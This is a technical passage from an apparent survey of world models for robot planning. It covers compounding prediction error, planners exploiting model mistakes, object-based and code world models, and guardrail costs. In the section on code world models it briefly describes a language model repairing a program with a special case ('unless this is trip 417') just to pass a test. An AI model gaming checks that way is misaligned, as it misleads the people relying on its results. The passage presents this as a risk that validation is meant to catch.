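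Write g for the gap between the predicted and the real position, and e for the largest error the model makes in one step. During the next step, the dynamics stretch the existing gap to at most L × g, and the model adds a new error of at most e:

g(n+1) ≤ L × g(n) + e

If the gap is zero at the start, then after H steps

g(H) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is exactly 1, each of the H terms equals e and the sum is H × e. For e = 0.01 m, the limits are:

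| L | After 10 pushes | After 50 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m |

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this that also covers random transitions, where L can be the smaller of the model's stretch factor and the real environment's. The limit assumes that every error is in the same direction. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go left or right, the typical gap on the flat floor after fifty pushes would be at most about √50 × 1 cm, or 7 cm.

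However, e has to hold in *every* state, including states the model reaches only through its own mistakes. Engineers usually measure it on recorded data. *AlayaWorld* (2026) describes this problem in video models, which learn from clean recorded frames but then have to continue from their own generated frames, which contain errors. The one-step error may therefore grow during a rollout, in which case the limit in the table would be too low.

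### From wrong predictions to lost reward

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, turns errors in a model into errors in predicted reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

V is the total discounted reward that a policy earns in the real environment, and V̂ is the total that the model predicts for the same policy. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that still count. The second term contains the square of the effective horizon, so errors in the transition function matter much more than errors in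 reward when the robot plans far ahead.

With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and no policy can have a return above 100. Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state. One state's probability is then 0.01 too low and another's is 0.01 too high, so ε_T is 0.02 and the lemma's error bound is 99. If the model misplaces 2% of the probability, the bound is 198, which exceeds the maximum return.

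Lobel and Parr traced this excess to the standard proof, which in effect lets the model misplace the same probability again and again. They tracked the share of probability on which the model and the environment still agree, which is at least 0.99^t after t steps in this example. This gives a limit of

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

or about 50 for the 1% error. No smaller limit would cover every case. If a robot earns 1 on every step forever, but its model gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good, the model predicts a total of about 50 and the robot earns 100. A robot that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the limit, since the model may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it should have picked.

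These are worst cases, and typical errors are much smaller. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) tested a related limit for continuous states on 525 simulated set-ups, and it held in all of them. The median error was about 29 times smaller than the limit in one group of set-ups and 286 times smaller in the other. But in each group at least one error came within 0.1% of the limit, so an engineer can't assume that a limit 29 times smaller would hold.

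### Four reasons why a forecast fails

Error in the model is only one possible reason for a wrong forecast. If the aisle floor slopes and the model treats it as flat, for example, more data or a better network could fix the forecast.

True randomness limits how well even a perfect model can predict. If a wheel catches on the door frame at random in 2% of trips, the chance of fifty clean trips in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A perfect model can predict that figure, but not which trips will go wrong.

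Unseen state can look like randomness. To a robot that can't see locks, door 3 opens on some nights and stays shut on others for no apparent reason. A lock sensor would fix this, but no sensor would let the robot predict a truly random event. A record of past attempts can also help. Zhu notes that history may be useful even to a robot that sees the complete physical state, if it doesn't yet know how its environment behaves.

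The fourth reason is *chaos*, which can defeat a forecast even when the model is perfect, nothing is random and the state is visible. The standard example is the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into

4x(1 − x).

Suppose the true starting value is 0.3 and an instrument reads 0.300001. Applying the exact rule to both gives:

| Steps | From 0.3 | From 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
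| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

Substituting x = sin²θ shows why. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. An instrument accurate to one part in a billion rather than one part in a million extends the prediction by only about ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. A starting value correct to sixteen digits would allow roughly fifty steps of prediction.

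Averages stay predictable, as they do for rolls of a die. From almost any starting value, half of the values the map produces in the long run are above 0.5.

### When a planner finds the model's mistakes

So far the action sequence has been fixed in advance. When a planner uses the model's predictions to choose the actions, the model's errors can become much more harmful. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 candidate plans, and its model scores 990 of them correctly but wrongly rates ten bad ones as excellent. Picking a plan at random would give a 1% chance of getting one of the ten, but picking the plan with the best predicted score makes it almost certain. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

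*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners using published latent world models choose plans that the model predicts will succeed but that fail when carried out. In one task, a simulated agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 candidate plans per round, and the researchers carried out its current plan after every round. With a model called DINO-WM, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The planner's score for its plans, calculated from the model's predictions, kept improving throughout.

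They repeated the test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of those problems, and in two of those six it failed on none.

The model's own output is a poor guide to whether a plan will fail. Tian and colleagues tested whether the predicted cost could distinguish failed plans from successful ones. Given a random pair with one of each, it ranked them correctly 51% of the time on the two-room task, where guessing would give 50%. The best of several standard tests for unfamiliar predictions reached 63% on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on the two-room task but not on the cube task, where the bad plans were sequences of ordinary actions that the model mispredicted.

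A different check worked much better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the action between two successive predicted states. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the planner penalises the plan. This raised success on the two-room task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time across the models they tested. They also traced many of the failures on that task to some position labels in the training data that didn't match the images. After retraining on corrected labels, the model reached 82%.

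*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample candidates. All of them overestimated their future reward by similar amounts, and there was no evidence that the main gradient-based planner exploited the model's errors more than the sampling planners did. *CriticJEPA* (2026) suggests using the model mainly to judge plans that come from elsewhere, because a planner that can choose any action may drift towards unfamiliar ones that the model rates too highly.

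*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even a very good model usually can't rule out exploitation. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. If a robot can adjust its action probabilities continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from models that rank all policies correctly or rate them all the same. The proof shows that whenever the predicted and real rewards don't improve in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one.

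This result sounds worse than it is, because the wrongly ranked policies may be almost equally good. The paper therefore also asks when the model and the environment can disagree about two policies by more than ε each. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the next-state probability, they can't as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1 (the most a robot can earn in one step), this *safe horizon* is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps.

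### What helps, and how much

Shorter rollouts are the most direct response to that formula. In the comparison of gradient and sampling planners, the average overestimate was 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. Most of this overestimate was already present at 10 steps, because the planner needs an estimate of the reward after the plan ends, and that estimate was too high. Without one, a robot that looks five steps ahead would enter an aisle even if it had a dead end at step twenty.

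Observing the real position again removes the accumulated gap. In the crate example with L = 1.1, a robot that measures the position exactly after every five pushes never has a gap above 0.06 m. Without these measurements, the limit over fifty pushes is 11.6 m. If each measurement can be off by 2 cm, the limit with measuring is 0.09 m. But a new image corrects only the state, so every new search can find the same mistakes in the model. On the cube task, Tian and colleagues report 64% success for a single plan and 70% with replanning. Adding their check to replanning raised success to 81%.

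**Ensembles** are groups of models trained separately to make the same prediction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that agreement between them gives some confidence in the prediction, while disagreement suggests they may be extrapolating beyond their data. If five models predict crate positions within 1 cm of each other on a dry floor and 40 cm apart on a wet one, the planner can avoid the wet floor. A method called MOReL treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. An ensemble trained on the wrong position labels from the two-room task would probably have agreed on many of the bad plans.

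**Training on imperfect inputs** prepares a model for its own errors. Engineers can add noise to the recorded states, or let the model run for several steps during training and correct the result. Noise helped in the orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues, and longer training rollouts helped in RoboJEPA. *AlayaWorld* notes that such methods usually need simulated errors, extra training on long rollouts, or a recipe designed for one model. These methods also can't cover every model error a planner might find.

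**Predicting at a coarser time scale** leaves fewer steps in which errors can build up. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) compares a one-step model with one that predicts the state several steps ahead directly from the planned actions. For the one-step model, both terms in the upper bound on error grow with H(H − 1)/2, where H is the number of steps. For the multi-step model, one of these terms grows only with H − 1, so at 50 steps its multiplier is 49 instead of 1,225. The multi-step model also made better long-range predictions in a simulated lunar landing.

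Such a model has more to learn, because four possible actions at each of ten steps give about a million sequences. It can also lose information about what happens between the states it predicts. The models that Tian and colleagues tested predict one state for every five actions. In a navigation task, the sum of those five actions could be recovered almost perfectly from two successive states, but nothing useful could be recovered about their order. Order can matter because going forwards then left may lead to the same place as going left then forwards, but one of those routes may hit a door frame.

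### How long current models stay consistent

Video models have improved quickly, but their memory of places still fades within a minute. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, tested 12 interactive models released in 2025 and 2026, including Google's Genie 3. To measure memory, they steered each model away from a place and back, reconstructed the scene in 3D from both parts of the video, and compared the two. These are the average first-person scores of the 12 models, out of 100:

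| | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following commands | 83 | 84 | 80 |
| Picture quality | 72 | 68 | 62 |
| Memory of the scene | 65 | 54 | 41 |

A user who checked only whether the picture turned left on command would barely notice a decline. Genie 3 had the best memory score in the longest tests, but it scored 62, down from 80 in the shortest. The benchmark also tested mechanics, mostly whether walls and other obstacles stop the viewer, and all ten open models scored below 8 in first-person view. A planner that used one of these models could easily choose a route that goes through a wall.

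*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran ten open models for up to three minutes, with an AI agent steering the camera towards places likely to expose errors. A vision-language model rated the content of individual frames, such as whether objects had valid shapes, from 0 to 10. The rating fell by about 0.9 points a minute for the most stable model and 5.6 for the least stable. Older models often collapsed suddenly, while newer ones declined more slowly. Frames often still looked plausible after the geometry had gone wrong. When the camera returned to a place from a new direction, the scene was often entirely different.

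Genie 4 can keep a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the trial version of Genie 3, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites The Verge. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026).

Narrower subjects seem to be easier. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) ran models of robot manipulation for 64 seconds, or 1,280 frames, with 12 different image compressors, and no quality measure collapsed. The Wan 2.2 compressor started best but drifted fastest. By about nine seconds, its frames matched the real ones less closely than those from all of the researchers' own compressors. Someone choosing a compressor from a five-second test would therefore have picked the wrong one for long rollouts.

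These durations are hard to compare with developers' own claims. *From Generation to Simulation* cites claims of 40 seconds for a driving model and about a minute for others, but objects that the claims share no definition of stability.

The two-room experiment gives a rough idea of the limits of latent models. Each plan covered only 25 actions, and the final plan failed on 61% of the problems. That figure combines drift with exploitation, so it doesn't show how long the model would stay accurate on actions that a planner hadn't optimised against it.

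### Why feedback can make outcomes predictable

None of these durations sets a limit on how long a robot can work reliably, because a robot can keep looking. Take the crate that veers off course, with L = 1.1. After each push, the robot measures how far the crate is from the middle of the aisle and adjusts the next push to remove 0.6 of that offset. Then

next offset = 1.1 × offset − 0.6 × offset + new error = 0.5 × offset + new error.

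If each push adds at most 1 cm of new error, the offset never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cm, however many pushes the aisle takes. An observer can't predict the individual corrections, because they depend on unmeasured bumps. But the observer can predict the crate's final sideways position to within 2 cm, using the same model that was useless for a fifty-step forecast.

Measuring and correcting at each step also works for chaotic systems. The logistic map leaves x = 0.75 unchanged, but doubles any small deviation from it and reverses its sign. A controller can cancel this by measuring the deviation at each step and adding twice the measured value to the next x. With an instrument accurate to 0.001, an x that starts within 0.002 of 0.75 will stay within about 0.002 of it for as long as the controller runs. The forecast that failed by step 20 used an instrument a thousand times more accurate.

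General limits on rollout error can fail to reflect this benefit at all. The formula that Timor and colleagues tested gives a larger error limit the more strongly a policy reacts to differences in state, because it allows for the possibility that every reaction increases the difference. A robot that steers back to the middle of the aisle would therefore get a larger limit than one that ignores the middle. To account for the benefit of steering, an engineer has to analyse the robot and the crate together, which is also how certified error limits usually work.

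Feedback has to arrive in time, though. If the robot measured the crate only after every tenth push, new errors alone could move it 16 cm off course before the first correction. The sensor also has to measure what matters for the task, and the robot has to be able to undo the error. More frequent position measurements won't help if a tall crate has fallen over and the robot can't stand it up again.

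## Whether building a model from objects or programs makes it more predictable

Another way to limit prediction errors is to build the model from parts, such as objects and rules, instead of training one network to predict the whole scene. The model shouldn't need to learn anything new to handle a new arrangement of familiar parts, and an engineer can trace a wrong prediction to the part that caused it. People have always written domain models this way, and researchers are now trying to get machines to learn the parts.

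### Ten billion arrangements and one rule

Suppose ten aisles hold one crate each, and each crate can stand in any of ten positions. The crates can then be arranged in 10¹⁰ (ten billion) ways. If a model treated each arrangement as a separate case, most of them would never appear in its training data. But the rule "a push moves a crate one position forward, unless the crate is against the wall" covers them all, and a robot could learn it by pushing one crate along one aisle.

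If all ten crates stand in the same aisle, they can block each other, so the model has to cover pairs of crates. There are 45 pairs with 100 combinations of positions each, or 4,500 cases. One more shared rule, that a crate can't move into an occupied position, covers them all.

This saving mostly disappears when the crates lean on each other. Whether crate 4 falls when the robot removes crate 7 may depend on the weight and position of all the others. The same laws of force still apply to every crate, but the model has to solve them for the whole pile at once, and a rule about pairs of crates can give the wrong answer.

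Dividing a model into parts is a separate choice from writing it as code. A program can be one undivided block, and a neural network can have separate parts (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *PoE-World*).

### Predicting one object at a time

An object-based model first divides an image into *slots*, short lists of numbers each meant to describe one object. It then predicts each slot's next values, taking into account interactions such as collisions.

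*AXIOM* (2025) describes a system from the company Verses that learns simple video games in this way, without a neural network. It assigns each pixel to the slot that best fits the pixel's colour and position. It then groups the slots into types by colour and shape, so whatever it learns about one crate applies to every crate that looks the same. Each object moves according to a linear rule,

next state = D × state + b + noise,

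where D and b come from a library of motions, such as "falling" or "moving left", that all objects share. The choice of motion depends on the action, the object's type, and the type and distance of the nearest other object.

AXIOM adds a component to its model when nothing it has learned fits a new event. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge components that make similar predictions. For example, if it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, merging the components for those events gives a rule for the whole bottom edge.

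The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games of their own, with 10,000 steps of play in each. They compared it with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a system that learns quickly without a world model. These are the total rewards in five of the games:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
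| Drive | −49 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM did better than both other systems in six of the ten games, tied for first in two, and came last in Drive and Cross. The paper's text describes it as better or on par in every game, which doesn't match the paper's own table. Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player has to learn that the same thing happens in different places. This is good evidence that shared rules reduce the experience a system needs. But the researchers designed the games around plain, single-coloured objects that interact only occasionally, which suits AXIOM.

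They also changed the objects halfway through a game. AXIOM handled new shapes, but it treated objects with new colours as new types and had to relearn how they moved. Someone who knew how AXIOM assigns types could have predicted that problem. The researchers could fix it by setting AXIOM in advance to rely on shape.

In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) use neural networks for the same steps. In their system, STICA, an encoder splits a robot's first-person view into slots and a fixed background, and a transformer predicts each slot from the history of all of them. The policy also scores each slot from 0 to 1 for how much it matters to the decision, and gives less attention to low-scoring slots. They call this "causality-aware", but explain that they mean dependence between parts of the network's input, not causal inference.

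They tested STICA on eight tasks from Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to reach a target or press the right button among obstacles. They report an average score of 11.90 for STICA, 10.20 for DreamerV3, and 8.39 for TWM, a transformer world model that doesn't separate objects. (The eight scores they list for STICA average about 12.4.) STICA's advantage was large in a crowded button task, where it scored 11.52 and DreamerV3 scored 4.01. In the simplest task, which had fewer objects, DreamerV3 scored higher, with 19.13 to STICA's 13.63.

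The object-based world model doesn't seem to be the main reason for these results. Nishimoto and Matsubara tested it alone on two of the tasks and found only a marginal improvement over TWM. Directing the policy's attention to relevant objects helped much more. Safety Gym can count safety failures, but the paper reports only rewards, so the scores don't show whether STICA was safer.

### Writing the world model as a program

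A language model can also write the transition function as an ordinary program. For the warehouse robot, part of it might be:

```
def step(state, action):
    if action.kind == "drive":
        door = state.doors[action.door]
        if not door.locked:
            state.robot.room = door.other_side(state.robot.room)
    return state
```

This resembles a planning rule in PDDL, but a general programming language also allows loops, arithmetic and memory. To check the program, software runs it on every recorded state and action and compares its predictions with what happened next. Suppose the robot once failed to go through an unlocked door because its battery was at 2%. The program predicts that the robot is in the next room, so the test fails. The language model then receives the mismatch and has to repair the program.

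It might add the condition "unless the battery is below 5%", or it might add "unless this is trip 417", which would pass the same test. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes guarding against the second kind of repair by keeping a change only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of recordings.

*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the language model in this approach writes a program that simulates the environment, instead of simulating it directly. A planner can then run the finished program without calling the language model.

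*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) calls such programs "code world models", but *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses the name for language models trained on step-by-step records of running Python programs. If x is 3 and the next line sets y to x + 1, such a model predicts that y will be 4. It is a learned world model whose "world" is a running program. Its predictions come from network weights, so they can be wrong even when the program is simple. From here on, "code world model" means a program that a language model has written.

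### From one program to hundreds

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built an early system of this kind in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. Their agent explored small grid worlds and wrote one Python program to explain what it had seen. The program also had to predict that the agent could reach a reward, which gave the agent something to try next. The agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and could adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

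A single program gets harder to repair as it grows. PoE-World, the system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, therefore uses hundreds of small programs, each for one regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". It combines their predictions by multiplying them:

p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

Each θ is a weight that training fits to the recordings. Suppose one program gives a pushed crate a 0.9 probability of moving, and another gives a crate against a wall a 0.99 probability of staying put. For a pushed crate against a wall, with both weights at 1, the product is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for staying. The combined probability of staying is 0.099/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 92%, and doubling the second weight raises it to 99.9%. A program that predicts nothing about crates gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect on the result.

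PoE-World learned two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames each. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid skulls to reach a key. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then rearranged the parts of both games to make new versions. The new Pong had three balls and three opponents, and the new Montezuma's Revenge had a different map with more enemies and ladders. The agent got no demonstrations of the new versions, but it could practise for up to 3,000 steps.

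| System | Pong | Rearranged Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Rearranged Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PPO is a standard learning method that doesn't use a world model. The Pong score is the difference in points, and −21 is the worst possible. PoE-World lost at Pong by about the same margin in the original and new versions. In a separate count of planning attempts in Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the key in 5 of 9 on the original level and 4 of 9 on the rearranged one. Its knowledge transferred well to new arrangements, although it wasn't very reliable in either the original or the new ones.

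On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted the next observation correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed a set of rules that exclude physically impossible scenes, accuracy hardly changed, but planning succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts on each level. A model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well a planner will perform using it.

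### Card games and board games

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and recordings of five random games. Gemini wrote a program to simulate the game, and software turned the recordings into tests of the program. The system kept several drafts and chose which to repair next, favouring those that were accurate or rarely repaired. A planner then used the finished program to try out possible continuations and choose its moves.

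The programs were accurate for all five games in which the players can see everything. In the other five games, some information is hidden from each player. These are the results when the recordings revealed it:

| Game | Calls to the language model | Accuracy on new moves |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 99.8% |
| Quadranto | 6 | 100% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% |
| Hand of war | 144 | 98.1% |
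| Gin rummy | 500 | 75% |

Lehrach and colleagues invented Quadranto and Hand of war for the study, so Gemini couldn't have learned them from the internet. Gin rummy is well known, but its scoring has several stages that depend on each other, and the program still failed many tests after 500 calls. The complexity of the rules seems to have mattered more than the game's familiarity.

With these programs, the planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of war. The planner did well at gin rummy despite having a poor program for it, mainly because Gemini played that game very badly.

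### Agents that work out the rules themselves

More recent systems start without written rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover what its actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs, and 100% matches the performance of people playing for the first time.

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a workspace for writing and testing a program that simulates each game. Software replays everything that has happened so far and reports each of the program's wrong predictions. The language model then uses the program to search for a plan. While it carries out the plan, the software checks every step and cancels the remaining steps at the first wrong prediction.

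With Claude Fable 5, this set-up scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, its ordinary coding tool. Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the history | 62.3% |
| Without searching for plans in the program | 59.2% |
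| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Removing the check during action caused the biggest drop. In one game, the agent assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. Without the check, it continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. An incorrect program does much less damage if the agent stops at the first wrong prediction.

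In the same study, a rule learned in one place also worked in a new arrangement. In MazeBench, a 3D world with 256 rooms, the agent learned early on that players keep sliding on ice until something blocks them or they reach ordinary ground. About 25,000 actions later, it came to a different ice maze. It added the new layout to its program and found a 38-action route, and every prediction was correct as it followed that route. Zeng and colleagues selected this single example, so it doesn't show how often rules transfer this well.

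It is less clear that the model has to be a program. Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly simplified its program while keeping it consistent with the recordings. His later paper, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), tested the parts of this approach separately. One agent only had to keep a description of the game in words. The others added requirements one at a time, first maintaining a program, then simplifying it, then checking it against the recordings.

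| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Plus simplification | Plus checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41% | 45% | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59% | 51% | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73% | 70% | 73% | 75% |

Requiring a program didn't help on its own with GPT-5.5. The version with checks came first each time, though sometimes only narrowly. Each agent played each game once, so differences of a few points may be noise. All the agents could write and run short programs at any time.

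The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, completed every public level with only a description in words, and used 41% fewer actions than people did. When Zeng and colleagues tested the same model at the same effort without Schema in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it won only 15 of the 25 games. Rodionov's agent also runs in Codex. So part of Schema's advantage may come from making the agent keep *some* explicit account of the game, though the two set-ups differ in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so it may have seen material about them in training.

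### Rules that fit the recordings but not the world

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes programs that stay exact over long rollouts, an important advantage over a network whose small errors at each step build up. But, like a planning domain model, such a program is exact only with respect to its own rules.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a missing rule can go unnoticed in testing. In one board game, a tiebreak rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without this rule passed every test on random games. A planner using that program won 40.4% of its games against a planner with the true rules, when an even match would have given 49.5%.

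The expected harm from a missing rule is

harm = cost × (1 − r)^N,

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, N is the number of random games in the test, and the cost is how much the omission lowers the win rate. With r = 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 200 games misses it 0.6% of the time. The formula doesn't cover cases where the rule appears in the recordings but the language model still fails to write it down.

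The second problem was serious because models from the GPT-5 family didn't work out the missing rule even when Aguilar Martín gave them more examples in which it mattered. Aguilar Martín concluded that these models translate rules they have been told but don't infer new ones. This looks too general now, because the agents in Schema inferred the rules of many games from observation. Those agents could choose their own experiments, and software kept showing them which of their predictions were wrong.

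Better tests can help a lot. In another game that Aguilar Martín built, a faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one random game with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. For the warehouse, this means testing the program both on random driving and on routes that a planner would choose, such as a shortcut over the loading ramp.

### From camera images to exact rules

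A program needs a list of objects as input, and a real robot has to get that list from a camera. If the robot identifies each of ten crates correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole list is right only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the time. When the list is wrong, the program can make a wrong prediction even if its rules are perfect.

Most results for programs avoid this problem. ARC-AGI-3 supplies a clean grid, and Lehrach and colleagues supplied the state of each game in the recordings. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used an existing object detector for Atari, but they had to correct it by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

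A model can also draw the boundaries between objects in the wrong places. Two crates wrapped together in plastic film move as one object, and a crate on a forklift moves with the forklift until somebody puts it down. A model that starts with the wrong objects may need many strange rules to explain what they do. Even when the boundaries are right, the model has to keep track of which object is which. STICA's encoder produces its slots in a random order, so during training the system has to match them up again at every step.

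One response is to keep several possible states and their probabilities, like the robot that is 69% sure a door is locked. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write programs that guess the hidden cards from what a player has seen. On new positions, the guesses were consistent with the evidence at least 98% of the time in three of the five games, but 94% in Hand of war and 54% in gin rummy. Another response is to stop when a prediction fails, as Schema does, although by then the robot may already have driven off a ramp.

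A list of objects also leaves out physical detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes how every practical world model has to balance compact abstraction against fine physical dynamics. A program that represents crates as rigid boxes can't predict that a damp one will sag. PoE-World, for instance, predicts a generic downward path for a falling player instead of modelling the physics of landing.

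*Code World Model* (2026) combines the two approaches. A program keeps track of the state, and a video model turns it into realistic pictures. The pictures may show a sagging crate, but the program, in which the crate is still rigid, determines what happens next.

### Whether large networks need built-in parts

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes the more basic objection that the diversity of the training data sets the limit on how well a model can generalise, and that the model's structure affects only how efficiently it approaches this limit. If so, building in objects might reduce the data a model needs, but it wouldn't let the model handle anything that a large enough network trained on diverse data couldn't.

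The team presents this as a premise rather than a tested result. Some evidence supports it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no built-in objects or rules, planned about as well as the best classical planner, while the narrowly trained models of Emami and colleagues mostly failed on larger problems.

An operator usually has recordings from one building, with few examples of the situations that matter most. Structure helps when data is this limited, as it did for AXIOM after 10,000 steps and PoE-World after less than a minute of play. Structured and unstructured approaches also overlap, because the best code world models come from large, unstructured networks that have learned to write programs.

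### Repeatability, foresight and inspection

A finished program is clearly more repeatable than a neural network, which must do its arithmetic in a carefully controlled order to match it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists exact reproducibility among the benefits of code.

The process that writes the program is much less repeatable. Lehrach and colleagues generated five programs for each game, rejected the bad ones and picked one of the rest at random for each match. Schema's agent keeps rewriting its program as it learns, so it may choose different routes in the same situation at different times. An operator who wants repeatable behaviour has to freeze both the program and the planner.

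Building a model from objects or programs helps with prediction when a new situation consists of familiar parts, as in the ice maze. But a program that predicts how each action would change the warehouse doesn't tell an observer which action the robot will choose, unless the observer also knows the robot's goal and planner. None of these studies measured how well people could predict an agent's next action, so the benefit for a human observer is plausible but untested.

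A policy can be a program too. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a world model "readable" if coding agents can examine it directly. In the paper, an agent reads an environment's source code and writes a program that chooses the actions. An engineer can then read both the model and the policy, which removes one of the reasons that someone who can predict the warehouse may still be unable to predict the robot.

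The clearest benefit is that people can inspect the model, but reading the code takes work. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, and Schema's program for MazeBench had about 2,000 lines after 20,000 actions. An engineer can find the rule behind a wrong prediction and change it, but the change may break something else. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent without the replay check revised its program to fit the current level, and the share of past events the program predicted correctly fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

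## Using a model to limit what a system can do

An operator who can't predict a robot's route may still be able to limit where it goes, for example by building the limits into its planning. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a system that uses a world model to predict the results of its actions and picks the actions with the lowest cost. Engineers fix part of this cost in advance. LeCun later described *guardrail* costs, such as a large penalty for hurting somebody. He considers such a system controllable by design because it acts only to minimise costs that people chose.

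Suppose the warehouse robot minimises its travel time in seconds, plus a penalty of 1,000 if it enters room D while a person is in it. A shortcut through room D saves 20 seconds. If there is a 5% chance that somebody is in the room, the expected penalty is 50, so the robot should take the longer route. But if its world model predicts a 1% chance, the expected penalty is 10 and the robot takes the shortcut. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this as how errors in a world model become safety problems, since an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Model exploitation makes such mistakes more likely when the planner compares many routes.

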